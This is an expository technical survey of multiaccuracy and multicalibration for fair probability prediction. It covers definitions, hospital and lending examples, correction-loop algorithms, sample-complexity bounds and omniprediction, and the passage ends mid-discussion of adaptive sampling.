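# Efficient Algorithms for Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration

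## What multiaccuracy and multicalibration require, and what counts as efficient

Multiaccuracy and multicalibration are conditions on algorithms that predict probabilities, such as the chance that a borrower repays a loan or that a patient returns to hospital. A predictor that meets them is reliable for each group in a large collection of groups, which may overlap. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, by Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2017), introduced both as standards of fairness. Later work usually cites the paper as 2018, the year it appeared at a conference.

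The motivating case is a mortgage lender. Suppose the members of some community are, on average, unlikely to repay. An algorithm designed to maximize the lender's profit may focus on other applicants and give everyone in the community the same low probability of repayment. That probability is correct on average, but it shuts out the members who would have repaid, and requiring accuracy only for the community as a whole does not help them. The paper instead requires accuracy on every subgroup that some limited kind of computation can identify from the data, such as every subgroup defined by a combination of four attributes or by a small decision tree. The paper acknowledges that this offers little to qualified applicants if the records are biased or contain nothing that distinguishes those applicants from the rest.

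### Predictors, outcomes and groups

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that uses risk scores to decide which patients receive a follow-up visit. Let X be a patient's record, and let Y be 1 if the patient later suffers an adverse event and 0 otherwise. A predictor p assigns each record a probability p(X) between 0 and 1. The true probability p\*(X) is the chance of the event given everything in the record. Nobody observes p\*, and the hospital sees only whether each patient had the event.

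A group is a set of patients, described by a function g that equals 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. For example, patients over 70, patients of the north clinic, and patients over 70 at the north clinic are three groups. C is the collection of all groups of interest. The hospital could correct the score separately in each group only if the groups were few and did not overlap. When groups overlap, a 75-year-old at the north clinic would receive one corrected score as an older patient and a different one as a north clinic patient.

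The requirements for different groups cannot contradict one another, because the true probabilities p\* satisfy all of them for any collection of groups. Some other fairness standards lack this property. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of rain forecasts for two cities, one given an 80% chance of rain each day and the other 20%. Even if it then rains on exactly 80% and 20% of days, dry days in the first city had higher forecasts than dry days in the second, so a perfect forecaster would fail a rule that requires equal errors across cities. The paper also proves that multicalibration requires almost no loss of accuracy. Any existing predictor can be turned into a multicalibrated one whose expected squared error is larger by at most a small multiple of the permitted calibration error.

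### Calibration, multiaccuracy, multicalibration

A predictor is calibrated if its scores mean what they appear to mean. Among patients with score 0.3, about 30% have the event, and likewise for every other score v. The patients who share a score form a level set of the predictor. The usual measure of failure, the expected calibration error, adds up the bias over the level sets, each weighted by its share of the population:

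$$\mathrm{ECE}(p)=\sum_{v}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{p(X)=v\}\,(v-Y)\big]\Big|.$$

The symbol **1**{p(X) = v} equals 1 when the patient's score is v and 0 otherwise, so each term is the fraction of patients with score v times the gap between v and their actual rate of illness. Calibration alone is a weak condition, because a hospital that gives every patient the overall average rate is perfectly calibrated but can't use the scores to tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

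Multiaccuracy brings in the groups but ignores the level sets. Within every group, the average prediction must be close to the average outcome. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, write the error as

$$\mathrm{MA}(p)=\max_{g\in C}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(X)\,(Y-p(X))\big]\Big|.$$

Since Y equals p\*(X) on average given X, replacing Y with p\*(X) doesn't change the formula's value. A hospital can therefore test the condition using recorded outcomes, without knowing the true probabilities.

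A predictor can be multiaccurate on a group and still be wrong about every member. Suppose each member's true probability of falling ill is 1/2, and the predictor gives half the members a score of 1 and the other half a score of 0. Its average score is exactly right, but it is not calibrated within the group, because half the people with each score fall ill. The bias is therefore 1/2 on both level sets. Multiaccuracy would catch the error only if the collection also contained a group with more people from one half than from the other. If 60% of such a group had a score of 1 and 40% had a score of 0, its average score would be 0.6 against a true rate of 0.5. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (Gopalan, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes this weakness as overconfidence, since a multiaccurate predictor can give extreme scores inside a group without any basis for them. The paper also notes that many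 of the fairness and accuracy guarantees known for multicalibration do not follow from multiaccuracy alone. Multiaccuracy is, however, easier to obtain.

Multicalibration combines the two ideas and requires calibration inside every group. Its error is the largest group-wise calibration error:

$$\mathrm{MC}(p)=\max_{g\in C}\;\sum_{v}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{p(X)=v\}\,(v-Y)\big]\Big|.$$

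When this quantity is at most ε, the predictor has multicalibration error ε. The condition is stronger than multiaccuracy on every group plus calibration on the population as a whole, a combination known as calibrated multiaccuracy. A small example separates them. Let a hospital have two clinics of equal size, and let each clinic give half its patients the score 0.25 and half the score 0.75. The actual rates of illness are these:

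| | Patients with score 0.25 | Patients with score 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| North clinic | 50% | 50% |
| South clinic | 0% | 100% |
| Both clinics | 25% | 75% |

The bottom row shows that the score is perfectly calibrated for the hospital as a whole. It is also multiaccurate on both clinics, since the average score and the average rate are both 50% at each. But the score carries no information about patients at the north clinic, and at the south clinic it understates how well the hospital could predict outcomes. Each of the four cells holds a quarter of the patients and is off by 0.25, so the two cells at each clinic give a multicalibration error of 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8.

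Some papers represent a group in these formulas by +1 for members and −1 for everyone else, which changes errors by at most a constant factor as long as the whole population counts as a group. Algorithms restrict the predictor to a finite grid of scores, such as 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95. If every patient had a unique score, each level set would hold one person, and we could not tell from a sample whether the score was right. Rounding to a grid with spacing 0.1 moves each prediction by at most 0.05, so it adds at most 0.05 to the error.

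### The averaged error and the 2018 version

The error ε weights each group by its share of the population and averages the biases of the level sets within a group, weighted by their size. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues used a stricter, conditional measure. They call a predictor α-calibrated on a group if one can set aside at most a fraction α of the members so that, for every score v, the remaining members with that score have an average true probability within α of v. A predictor is α-multicalibrated if it is α-calibrated on every group in C. Their theorems assume that every group makes up at least a fraction γ of the population, because a group with three members in the sample is too small to check.

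The averaged and conditional definitions differ most for small groups. Suppose a group contains 2% of the patients and every score in it is 0.3 too low. Its averaged error is 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006, so a hospital aiming for ε = 0.01 would accept the predictor. Its conditional error is 0.3, which is the relevant number for someone in that group. The averaged definition protects small groups only if ε is small compared with their size.

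*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (Collina and colleagues, 2026) converts the conditional 2018 guarantee into the averaged one. On a group of share at least γ, an α-calibrated predictor has averaged error of order α. On a smaller group the averaged error is at most γ, because no prediction is off by more than 1. Overall, ε is therefore of order α + γ. Converting in the opposite direction requires a much smaller ε. If the averaged error is ε, then the error per member in a group of share γ is at most ε/γ. By Markov's inequality, the members whose level set is off by more than α make up at most a fraction ε/(γα) of the group, and this bound drops to α only when ε ≤ α²γ. For α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05 that means ε = 0.0005, whereas a conditional guarantee with the same α and γ yields only ε ≤ 0.2. A sample bound in terms of α and γ must therefore be converted before it can be compared with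 one in terms of ε.

Summing over scores in the averaged error also prevents a predictor from making its error look small by using many scores. If the measure were the largest single term instead, a predictor could use a thousand different scores, each for 0.1% of the patients, and no term could exceed 0.001 however wrong the scores were. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues discuss this kind of evasion and prevent it by measuring the bias relative to the size of each level set.

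### Swap multicalibration

In the formula for MC(p) an auditor picks one group and then totals its bias over all scores. Swap multicalibration lets the auditor pick a new group for each score:

$$\mathrm{sMC}(p)=\sum_{v}\;\max_{g\in C}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{p(X)=v\}\,(v-Y)\big]\Big|.$$

The new quantity reverses the order of the sum and the maximum, so it is never smaller than the old one and can be much larger. Suppose there are ten scores and ten clinics, with 1% of the patients in each combination of score and clinic. At the first score, the rate of illness is 0.2 above the score in the first clinic and 0.2 below it in the second. At the second score, the same holds for the second and third clinics, and so on, until the tenth score pairs the tenth clinic with the first. All other combinations are exact. The scores are then calibrated for the hospital as a whole, but each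 clinic has errors at two scores, for a total of 0.004. The worst clinic at each score contributes 0.002, so the swap error over the ten scores is 0.02, five times the ordinary error.

Gopalan, Kim and Reingold (2023) introduced swap multicalibration in *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration* and argued that it is essentially no harder to achieve than ordinary multicalibration. They gave two reasons. First, the algorithms then known already achieved it, because they examine one score at a time and look for any group on which the predictions are off at that score. Second, rounding the scores of a predictor with ordinary error ε to a grid of spacing δ gives a swap error of at most 2√(ε/δ) + δ. This bound can be much larger than ε. For example, it is 0.3 when ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.1. Okoroafor later proved that for rich collections, swap multicalibration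 requires more samples than ordinary multicalibration when the learner has unlimited computing time, so the claim that the two are about equally hard needs qualification.

### One predictor for many decisions

*Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) extended interest in multicalibration beyond fairness by connecting it to a practical problem in machine learning. Normally, one trains a model to minimize a particular loss function, which assigns a penalty to each pair of action and outcome, and a different loss function requires retraining. In medicine, these penalties differ sharply between decisions. Recommending a daily aspirin carries very different risks from recommending a cardiac catheterization, and future treatments will carry others.

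An omnipredictor is a single predictor that serves a whole family L of loss functions. Once someone names a loss ℓ, a simple rule k_ℓ turns each predicted probability into an action, without another look at the data. The rule picks the action that would be best if the prediction were the true probability. If a needless treatment costs 1 and a missed one costs 9, for example, the expected cost favours treatment whenever the predicted risk is above 1/(1+9) = 0.1; with equal costs the threshold is 0.5. The requirement is that for every ℓ in L

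$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Y,\,k_\ell(p(X)))\big]\;\le\;\min_{c\in C}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Y,c(X))\big]+\varepsilon,$$

where C now plays the part of a set of competing decision rules. *Omnipredictors* shows that a predictor multicalibrated on C meets this requirement for all convex losses that satisfy mild smoothness conditions, and that it competes even with weighted sums of functions in C. For non-convex losses the implication can fail.

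The result made multicalibration attractive to people with no particular interest in fairness. Noarov and Roth (2026) point out in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* that omniprediction and multicalibration are distinct goals, and that there are more direct ways to achieve omniprediction. Lu and colleagues list several tasks, including omniprediction, for which calibrated multiaccuracy is enough.

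### The richness of a collection

The difficulty of satisfying all the groups depends on how many there are, and for a finite collection C the size |C| is a natural measure. Many collections are infinite but can still be simple, such as the groups "patients aged between a and b" for all numbers a and b. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this simplicity. It is the size d of the largest set of points that the groups can split in every possible way, meaning that for each subset, some group contains those points and none of the others in the set.

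Age intervals have VC dimension 2. For two patients aged 40 and 70, the interval from 30 to 50 contains only the first, 60 to 80 only the second, 30 to 80 both, and 10 to 20 neither, so intervals can pick out all four subsets. Intervals cannot pick out every subset of three patients, whatever their ages, because any interval that contains the youngest and the oldest also contains the one in between. For example, any interval that contains the patients aged 40 and 70 also contains a patient aged 55.

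For a finite collection C, the VC dimension is at most log₂|C|, because splitting d points in every possible way takes 2^d different groups. Suppose the hospital records 100 yes-or-no attributes, and there is one group for each way of fixing the values of four of them. There are 62,739,600 such groups, so their VC dimension is at most 25. The actual dimension of a collection is often lower than this bound.

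### Three costs and two ways to reach the groups

Efficiency in this field has several parts, and an algorithm can do well on one of them and badly on another.

The first measure of efficiency is the number of labelled samples, meaning patients whose outcomes are known. Records are plentiful, but outcomes take time and money to collect, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues count only the labelled samples. The number that suffices grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, |C|. For example, to check a fixed predictor for multiaccuracy to within ε = 0.05 with 95% confidence, (2/ε²)·ln(2|C|/0.05) samples are enough. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true average. The formula gives about 2,950 patients for one group, about 17,300 for all 63 million combinations of four attributes, and fewer than 33,000 for the roughly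 18 quadrillion groups produced by going up to combinations of ten. For infinite collections, the VC dimension takes the place of the logarithm. Learning a predictor is harder than checking one, since the algorithm chooses its predictor after seeing the data, and multicalibration also needs accurate averages on each level set, but in both cases the dependence on the number of groups is still logarithmic.

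An algorithm that checks the groups one by one for violations has a manageable running time with 63 million groups but not with 18 quadrillion, even though the larger number requires less than twice as large a sample.

The last measure of efficiency is the size of the final predictor, which the hospital has to store and evaluate for each new patient. The true probabilities p\* may be so irregular that only an enormous table could hold them, but a multicalibrated predictor can be much smaller. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that for any p\* there is a multicalibrated predictor whose size depends on α, γ and the size of the test for group membership, but not on the number of groups.

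Algorithms also differ in the kind of predictor they return. Some return a randomized predictor, which draws a new score from a distribution each time it is used. The definitions above still apply if the probability of the score v replaces **1**{p(X) = v}. Noarov and Roth observe that randomized predictors fit poorly with the goal of trustworthy scores, because two identical patients can receive different scores by chance. A deterministic predictor avoids this because it is a fixed function of the record.

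Whether running time is a serious obstacle depends on how the algorithm accesses the groups. If it uses an explicit list, its running time grows at least in proportion to the length of the list. It can instead use a learning algorithm to search the collection C without listing it. Given patients with numerical labels, such as the predictor's current errors, this search routine returns a group on which the labels are large on average, or some function that does nearly as well. This is easy for age intervals, because once the patients are sorted by age, a single pass finds the interval with the largest total. An algorithm that accesses C only through such a routine is oracle-efficient if its running time is polynomial when each call counts as one step. If the routine is also fast, the total running time can be polynomial in d even when C is infinite. A small VC dimension does not guarantee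 that a fast routine exists.

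## Learning a multiaccurate predictor by repeated correction

Suppose the hospital has a list of all its groups and wants a multiaccurate score. It can start with any score, look for a group whose average prediction is wrong, shift the predictions in that group until the average is right, and repeat. Correcting one group can make the average wrong in another group that overlaps with it, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that the process still ends, after a number of corrections that does not depend on how many groups there are.

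### The correction loop

Their Algorithm 3.1 aims at the conditional form of multiaccuracy, which the 2018 paper calls "multi-AE", for "accurate in expectation". Within every group, the average prediction must be within α of the average true probability, and every group must make up at least a fraction γ of the population. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Give every patient the prediction 1/2.
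2. Go through the groups. For each one, compare the members' average prediction with their rate of illness, as estimated from patients whose outcomes are known.
3. If the two differ by more than a set tolerance, add the difference to every member's prediction. Replace any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0.
4. Stop after a full pass over the groups that produces no correction.

If the loop stops, every group has just passed the check, so the predictor is multiaccurate.

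Suppose two overlapping groups, A and B, divide the patients into four cells of equal size. The collection C contains only A and B, and we assume for now that the hospital knows the exact rate of illness in each group.

| Cell | True rate | Start | After correcting A |
|---|---|---|---|
| In neither group | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| In A only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| In B only | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| In both | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

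Group A consists of the second and fourth cells. Its true rate is (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.7 and its average prediction is 0.5, so the loop adds 0.2 to the prediction in both cells. Group B consists of the third and fourth cells, with a true rate of 0.6. The correction to A raised B's average prediction from 0.5 to (0.5 + 0.7)/2 = 0.6, so B needs no correction. The predictor is now multiaccurate on both groups, and its mean squared distance from the true rates fell from 0.09 to 0.07.

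The number of corrections depends on the order in which the loop checks the groups. If it checks B first, with a tolerance of 0.05, it adds 0.1 to B, adds 0.15 to A, and then subtracts 0.075 from B, after which both groups pass. With a tolerance of zero, it would alternate between the groups forever, and its predictions would approach those in the last column of the table.

### Why the loop stops

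The proof measures progress by the predictor's mean squared distance to the true probabilities, E[(p\*(X) − p(X))²], rather than by the number of violated groups, which can rise after a correction. The hospital cannot compute this distance, but the proof doesn't require it to.

Let g be a group with share w of the population, and let δ be the gap between its true rate and its average prediction. Adding δ to the members' predictions changes the squared distance only inside the group, and it falls by

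$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(X)\,(p^*(X)-p(X))^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[g(X)\,(p^*(X)-p(X)-\delta)^2\big]=2\delta\cdot w\delta-\delta^2w=w\delta^2.$$

In the example, w is 1/2 and δ is 0.2, which gives the drop of 0.02 from 0.09 to 0.07. Clipping a prediction to the range from 0 to 1 never moves it further from the true probability, which also lies in that range.

Each correction is made on a group of share at least γ with a gap of about α or more, so it lowers the squared distance by at least about α²γ. The distance starts at no more than 1/4, since no probability is further than 1/2 from the starting value, and can't fall below zero. The loop therefore makes O(1/(α²γ)) corrections.

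Errors in the estimated rates change only the constant in the bound on the number of corrections. Suppose each estimate is within α/4 of the group's true rate, and the loop corrects a group when the estimated gap exceeds 3α/4. Any group left uncorrected then has a true gap of at most α, and each correction still lowers the squared distance by at least 3α²γ/16. The loop therefore makes at most 4/(3α²γ) corrections, which is fewer than 2,700 for α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05.

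This also limits the size of the predictor. The hospital stores each correction as a group and a shift, in the order they were made, and scores a new patient by applying them in that order. Even if the hospital started with 63 million groups, the score uses fewer than 2,700 of them.

### Samples and running time

The algorithm uses outcomes only to estimate the rate of illness in each group, since the average prediction in a group depends only on patients' records. The hospital can therefore list all the rates it needs before it sees any data. It can estimate them all from one sample, as long as the sample is large enough that a misleading estimate for any group is unlikely. Multicalibration loses this advantage because it needs the rates of illness in level sets, which change whenever the predictor does.

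By Hoeffding's inequality, sampling 8·ln(2|C|/0.05)/α² members of each group is enough to estimate every rate to within α/4 with 95% confidence. For α = 0.1 and 63 million groups, that is about 17,300 members. If the smallest group contains 5% of patients, the hospital needs 20 times as many patients in total, or roughly 346,000. In general, the number of labelled samples is of order log|C|/(α²γ), up to further logarithmic factors.

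The paper gets a factor of 1/γ here, where a cruder argument would give 1/γ². The cruder argument estimates the number of sick people in each group as a fraction of the whole population. For a 5% group and α = 0.1, that estimate must be accurate to within αγ/4 = 0.00125. The loop needs only the sickness rate inside the group, accurate to within α/4 = 0.025, and a sample with enough members of the group provides this.

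The running time is less favourable because each pass visits every group and, in the worst case, finds only one violation. The paper's bound on the number of checks is therefore of order |C|/(α²γ), or about 170 billion for 63 million groups and 2,700 corrections.

### Multiaccuracy from ordinary regression

A hospital could also reach multiaccuracy without a special algorithm. Consider predictors of the form p_λ(x) = 1/2 + Σ λ_g g(x), with one coefficient λ_g for each group, and choose the coefficients to minimize the expected squared error. The derivative with respect to a single coefficient is

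$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\lambda_g}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-p_\lambda(X))^2\big]=-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(X)\,(Y-p_\lambda(X))\big].$$

At the minimum every derivative is zero, so the right-hand side is zero for every group, which is the definition of multiaccuracy. Gopalan and colleagues describe multiaccuracy as the first-order optimality condition of a regression. The same holds for logistic regression, which passes the weighted sum through a curve that keeps predictions between 0 and 1, because the derivative of the logistic loss is also the group's average error, up to a constant factor.

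An approximate minimum is enough. If group g has an averaged bias of r = E[g(X)(Y − p_λ(X))], then raising λ_g by r lowers the squared loss by at least r². Coefficients whose loss is within ε² of the minimum therefore have a multiaccuracy error of at most ε.

The correction loop solves this regression one coefficient at a time, with clipping added. Shifting a group's predictions by its gap δ is the change to that group's coefficient that most reduces the loss when the other coefficients stay fixed. In the four-cell example, the regression gives λ_A = 0.2 and λ_B = 0, which is the same predictor the loop found.

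After the regression, patients in neither group still have a prediction of 0.5 against a true rate of 0.1, because no group in C contains them. Adding the whole population as a third group, which gives the regression an intercept, changes the predictions to 0.05, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.85. Every cell is then off by 0.05, and the mean squared distance falls from 0.07 to 0.0025. The remaining error comes from an interaction between A and B, which no weighted sum of the three groups can express.

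In practice one would use gradient boosting, which repeatedly fits a simple function to the current errors and adds a small multiple of it to the predictor. This can overfit. With 63 million coefficients and far fewer patients, a regression may match every recorded outcome exactly. All its derivatives are then zero on the sample, which is little evidence that it will predict well for the next patient. The loop with fixed questions avoids this because it stops once each group is within a tolerance that already allows for sampling error.

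### Correcting an existing classifier

The first practical version of the method was a form of boosting. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, considered customers of a commercial prediction service, who cannot retrain or inspect the model but can collect a modest set of labelled examples. Their algorithm, Multiaccuracy Boost, starts from the service's predictions instead of 1/2.

In each round a learning algorithm, which the paper calls the auditor, looks for a function h that correlates with the current errors. It searches the whole population, then separately the people the original model rated above 1/2 and the rest. If the strongest correlation is at most α, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it multiplies the predictions for the group with that correlation by e^(−ηh(x)), where η is a small step size, and renormalizes. The proof of convergence follows the pattern above, with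 logistic loss in place of squared distance. The number of rounds is of order ℓ/α², where ℓ is the original model's logistic loss, so a better original model needs fewer corrections.

The sample bound is weaker than the one for fixed questions because the auditor gets fresh data in each round of the analysis, which multiplies the number of samples by the number of rounds. Kim and colleagues state that they did not try to optimize the bound.

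They trained a neural network to classify faces as male or female on more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, then corrected it with 855 images from a set balanced by sex and skin colour. The auditor was a simple regression on a compressed version of each image, and it received no information about race or sex. The comparison method retrained the last two layers of the network, which requires full access to the model. These are the error rates on 415 test images:

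| | Original model | After Multiaccuracy Boost | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 9.9% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Women | 21.6% | 6.5% | 3.8% |
| Men | 0.4% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Dark-skinned women | 39.8% | 12.5% | 6.8% |

The correction took five rounds. It removed most of the errors on the groups with the highest initial error rates, although the auditor had no information about which groups these were, but it performed somewhat worse than retraining. The men's error rate rose. The paper's "do-no-harm" theorem permits this, since it guarantees only that the final error on an audited group making up a share γ of the population is at most three times its original error plus 4β, where β is any number with α ≤ βγ. For a group with an original error of 0.4%, even a small β allows a large relative increase.

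### An older result in complexity theory

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues credit the loop to *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* (Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, 2009), a paper unrelated to fairness. Given a family of tests and an arbitrary bounded function, possibly one that no efficient program can compute, the loop constructs a simple function, called a simulator, that has nearly the same correlation with every test as the original does. If the original function is p\* and the tests are the groups in C, the simulator is a multiaccurate predictor.

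The aim was to unify several known theorems. One of them, due to Frieze and Kannan, is that for any network there is a simple weighted graph with nearly the same number of links between any two sets of nodes. Here the "individuals" are pairs of nodes, and each choice of two sets defines a group of pairs.

Whenever some test has a correlation above ε with the remaining error, the 2009 algorithm adds ε times that test to a running total. Each step lowers the average squared error by at least 2ε² − ε² = ε², so the algorithm takes at most 1/ε² steps. It truncates a copy of the total to the permitted range and keeps the total itself untruncated. This complicates the proof, but it makes the simulator a single weighted sum with one truncation at the end. The 2018 version truncates after every correction, so its proof is shorter, but its predictor has to apply the corrections in order.

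Trevisan and colleagues also proved that a simulator cannot in general be much simpler than the tests. For any size s, there is a function for which every simulator of size s fails badly on some test that is larger than s by only a polynomial factor. In the hospital example, a score that is accurate on every group that programs of a certain size can pick out cannot, in general, be computed by a much smaller program. Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, got around this limit by letting the maximum test size depend on the function. For a constant level of accuracy, their randomized simulators pass tests polynomially larger than themselves.

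### The tight rate

The fixed-step version suits the averaged error MA(p), which needs no minimum group size. Suppose the hospital estimates E[g(X)Y] for every group to within ε/4. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes 8·ln(2|C|/0.05)/ε² labelled patients for 95% confidence. Whenever a group's estimated bias exceeds 3ε/4, the hospital shifts that group's predictions by ε/2 in the direction that reduces the bias. Each shift lowers the squared distance by at least ε²/4, so the loop stops within 1/ε² corrections. For ε = 0.05 and 63 million groups, the loop makes at most 400 corrections and needs about 69,000 labelled patients, four times as many as it takes to check a fixed predictor.

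This calculation assumes that the hospital has plenty of records without outcomes, from which it can compute the average predictions, but the rate is the same without them. Lu and colleagues describe a standard online algorithm that reads labelled patients one at a time and predicts each outcome before seeing it. After n patients, its average error on every group is of order √(log|C|/n). Averaging the n prediction rules it used gives a single predictor whose error on new patients is of the same order.

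For some collections C, every algorithm needs on the order of log|C|/ε² patients. Suppose the patients fall into R equally common types. The true rate for each type is either 1/2 + 10ε or 1/2 − 10ε, and the hospital does not know which. Let C contain every possible set of types, so that R = log₂|C|. Then C includes the group of all types that the predictor rates too low and the group of all types it rates too high. If the predictor has error at most ε on both groups, its average absolute error over all types is at most 2ε. A prediction on the wrong side of 1/2 is off by at least 10ε, so the predictor must be on the right side for at least 80% of the types. Finding the right side for one type takes on the order of 1/ε² patients of that type, so R types require on the order of log|C|/ε² patients in total.

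Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025) proved the general lower bound in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*. For any collection of VC dimension d, a learner with n samples has a worst-case multiaccuracy error of at least a constant times √(d/n). In the example above, d equals log₂|C|. They note that the bound matches, up to logarithmic factors, an earlier upper bound by Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025) in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*. Lu and colleagues restated the lower bound for finite collections and for randomized predictors. Randomization cannot help because multiaccuracy depends only on each patient's average prediction, so a hospital can replace a random score with its average without changing the error.

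## Extending the correction loop to multicalibration

The loop's predictor for groups A and B has the right average in both groups, but it is not calibrated inside B. Members of B with a prediction of 0.5 have a true rate of 0.3, those with a prediction of 0.7 have a true rate of 0.9, and the two errors cancel in the average. To find such errors, the loop has to check each set of group members who share a prediction, as well as the whole group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues do this in their Algorithm 3.2, which is only slightly longer than the loop for multiaccuracy but needs far more data.

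### Correcting one interval at a time

The algorithm cuts the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of width λ. The members of a group whose predictions lie in the same interval form what the paper calls a category. With λ = 0.1, every group has up to ten categories. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Give every patient the prediction 1/2.
2. Go through the groups and, within each group, through the intervals. Skip any category that holds less than a fraction αλ of its group.
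3. Compare the category's average prediction with its rate of illness. If the gap is too large, add it to every member's prediction, and clip the results to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Stop after a full pass that produces no correction.
5. Give all patients whose predictions lie in the same interval the average of those predictions.

The algorithm skips small categories because the sample contains too few of their members. A group has at most 1/λ categories, and each skipped one holds less than a fraction αλ of the group, so together they hold less than a fraction α. The 2018 definition allows a fraction α of each group to be set aside, so the conditional guarantee still holds. The rounding in step 5 moves each prediction by at most λ, so a predictor whose large categories are all accurate to within α is (α + λ)-multicalibrated after rounding, or 2α-multicalibrated if λ = α.

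A correction can move patients into a different interval, where they join patients whose predictions reached it in a different way. A category that passed its check earlier can then fail, so the algorithm may need many passes.

### The end of the four-cell example

The multiaccuracy loop gave the four cells the predictions in the third column below. Suppose the hospital continues from there with intervals of width 0.1, exact rates and a tolerance slightly below 0.1.

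| Cell | True rate | Multiaccurate on A and B | Multicalibrated on A and B | Whole population added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In neither group | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| In A only | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| In B only | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| In both | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Mean squared distance | | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0 |

Group A passes at first because all its members have the prediction 0.7 and their average true rate is 0.7. Group B has two categories. The patients at 0.7 are in both groups and have a rate of 0.9, so the algorithm raises their prediction to 0.9. The patients at 0.5 are in B only, and the algorithm lowers their prediction to 0.3. On the next pass, A's category at 0.7 contains only the patients in A alone, and the algorithm lowers their prediction to 0.5. Each of the three corrections changes the prediction for a quarter of the patients by 0.2 and reduces the mean squared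 distance by 0.01, so together they reduce it from 0.07 to 0.04.

The remaining 0.04 comes entirely from the patients in neither group, whom the algorithm never checks. This is why people usually add the whole population to C, as in the regression.

With the population added, the category at 0.5 contains the patients in neither group and those in A only. Their average rate is 0.3, so the algorithm lowers both cells to 0.3. This makes a correct prediction wrong for the patients in A only, but the mean squared distance still falls from 0.04 to 0.02. The check on A then restores their prediction to 0.5. Next, the population's category at 0.3 contains the patients in neither group and those in B only. Their average rate is 0.2, so the algorithm lowers both cells to 0.2. Two more corrections return the patients in B only to 0.3 and lower those in neither group to 0.1.

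Every prediction now equals the true rate, whereas the regression on the same three groups left every cell off by 0.05. The correction loop can express the interaction between A and B because it can apply different corrections to members of the same group when their predictions differ.

Multicalibration doesn't always recover the true rates. Suppose the rate were 1 for patients in both groups or in neither, and 0 for patients in only one. The average rate would then be 0.5 in A, in B and in the whole population, so a constant prediction of 0.5 would be perfectly multicalibrated. The algorithm would stop at once, and only a group such as "patients in both A and B" would reveal the error.

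### Bounding the number of corrections

The proof that the algorithm stops again follows the mean squared distance to the true probabilities. Let w be a category's share of the population, and let ν be the gap between its true rate and its average prediction. The algorithm sees only an estimate of the rate, so it shifts the predictions by ν − η, where η is the estimation error. The squared distance falls by at least

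$$w\,\big(2\nu(\nu-\eta)-(\nu-\eta)^2\big)=w\,(\nu^2-\eta^2).$$

Suppose the algorithm makes a correction only when the true gap is at least α/2, and the estimate is accurate to within α/4. Each correction then lowers the distance by at least 3α²w/16. Every group has a share of at least γ, and the algorithm skips categories below a fraction αλ of their group, so w is at least αλγ. The distance starts at no more than 1/4. The number of corrections is therefore at most

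$$\frac{1/4}{3\alpha^2\cdot\alpha\lambda\gamma/16}=\frac{4}{3\,\alpha^3\lambda\gamma},$$

which is O(1/(α³λγ)), the bound in the paper.

For α = λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the bound is about 267,000 corrections, compared with 2,700 for multiaccuracy. It is 1/(αλ) = 100 times higher because it assumes every correction falls on a category of the smallest permitted size, here 0.05% of all patients. In the four-cell example, each category held at least a quarter of the patients, and a few corrections were enough.

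As with Multiaccuracy Boost, a better starting predictor lowers the bound on the number of corrections, which is proportional to the initial mean squared distance. If a hospital starts with an existing score at a distance of 0.01, the bound is one twenty-fifth of what it would be at 0.25. *Multicalibration Yields Better Matchings* (2025) states its bound in this form, with the number of iterations proportional to an upper bound on the initial predictor's mean squared error.

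### Questions that depend on earlier answers

The hospital can no longer list its questions before it sees any outcomes. It now needs, for example, the rate among members of B whose current prediction is between 0.7 and 0.8. Which patients these are depends on earlier corrections, which the hospital computed from its sample. Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a set of patients chosen without looking at their outcomes, so a union bound over the groups in C no longer covers every question.

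The danger exists even when every answer is accurate. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, half of whom fall ill at random, and 1,000 yes-or-no attributes that are coin flips. For each attribute, it checks whether "yes" or "no" was the unlucky value, meaning the one whose patients were ill more often in the sample. The difference is typically about one percentage point, which is a small error because the true difference is zero. The hospital then groups the patients who have the unlucky value on more than half of the attributes. About 60% of this group fell ill in the sample, but the figure would be 50% among new patients. Each earlier answer carried a little information about the particular patients in the sample, and the definition of the group combined it.

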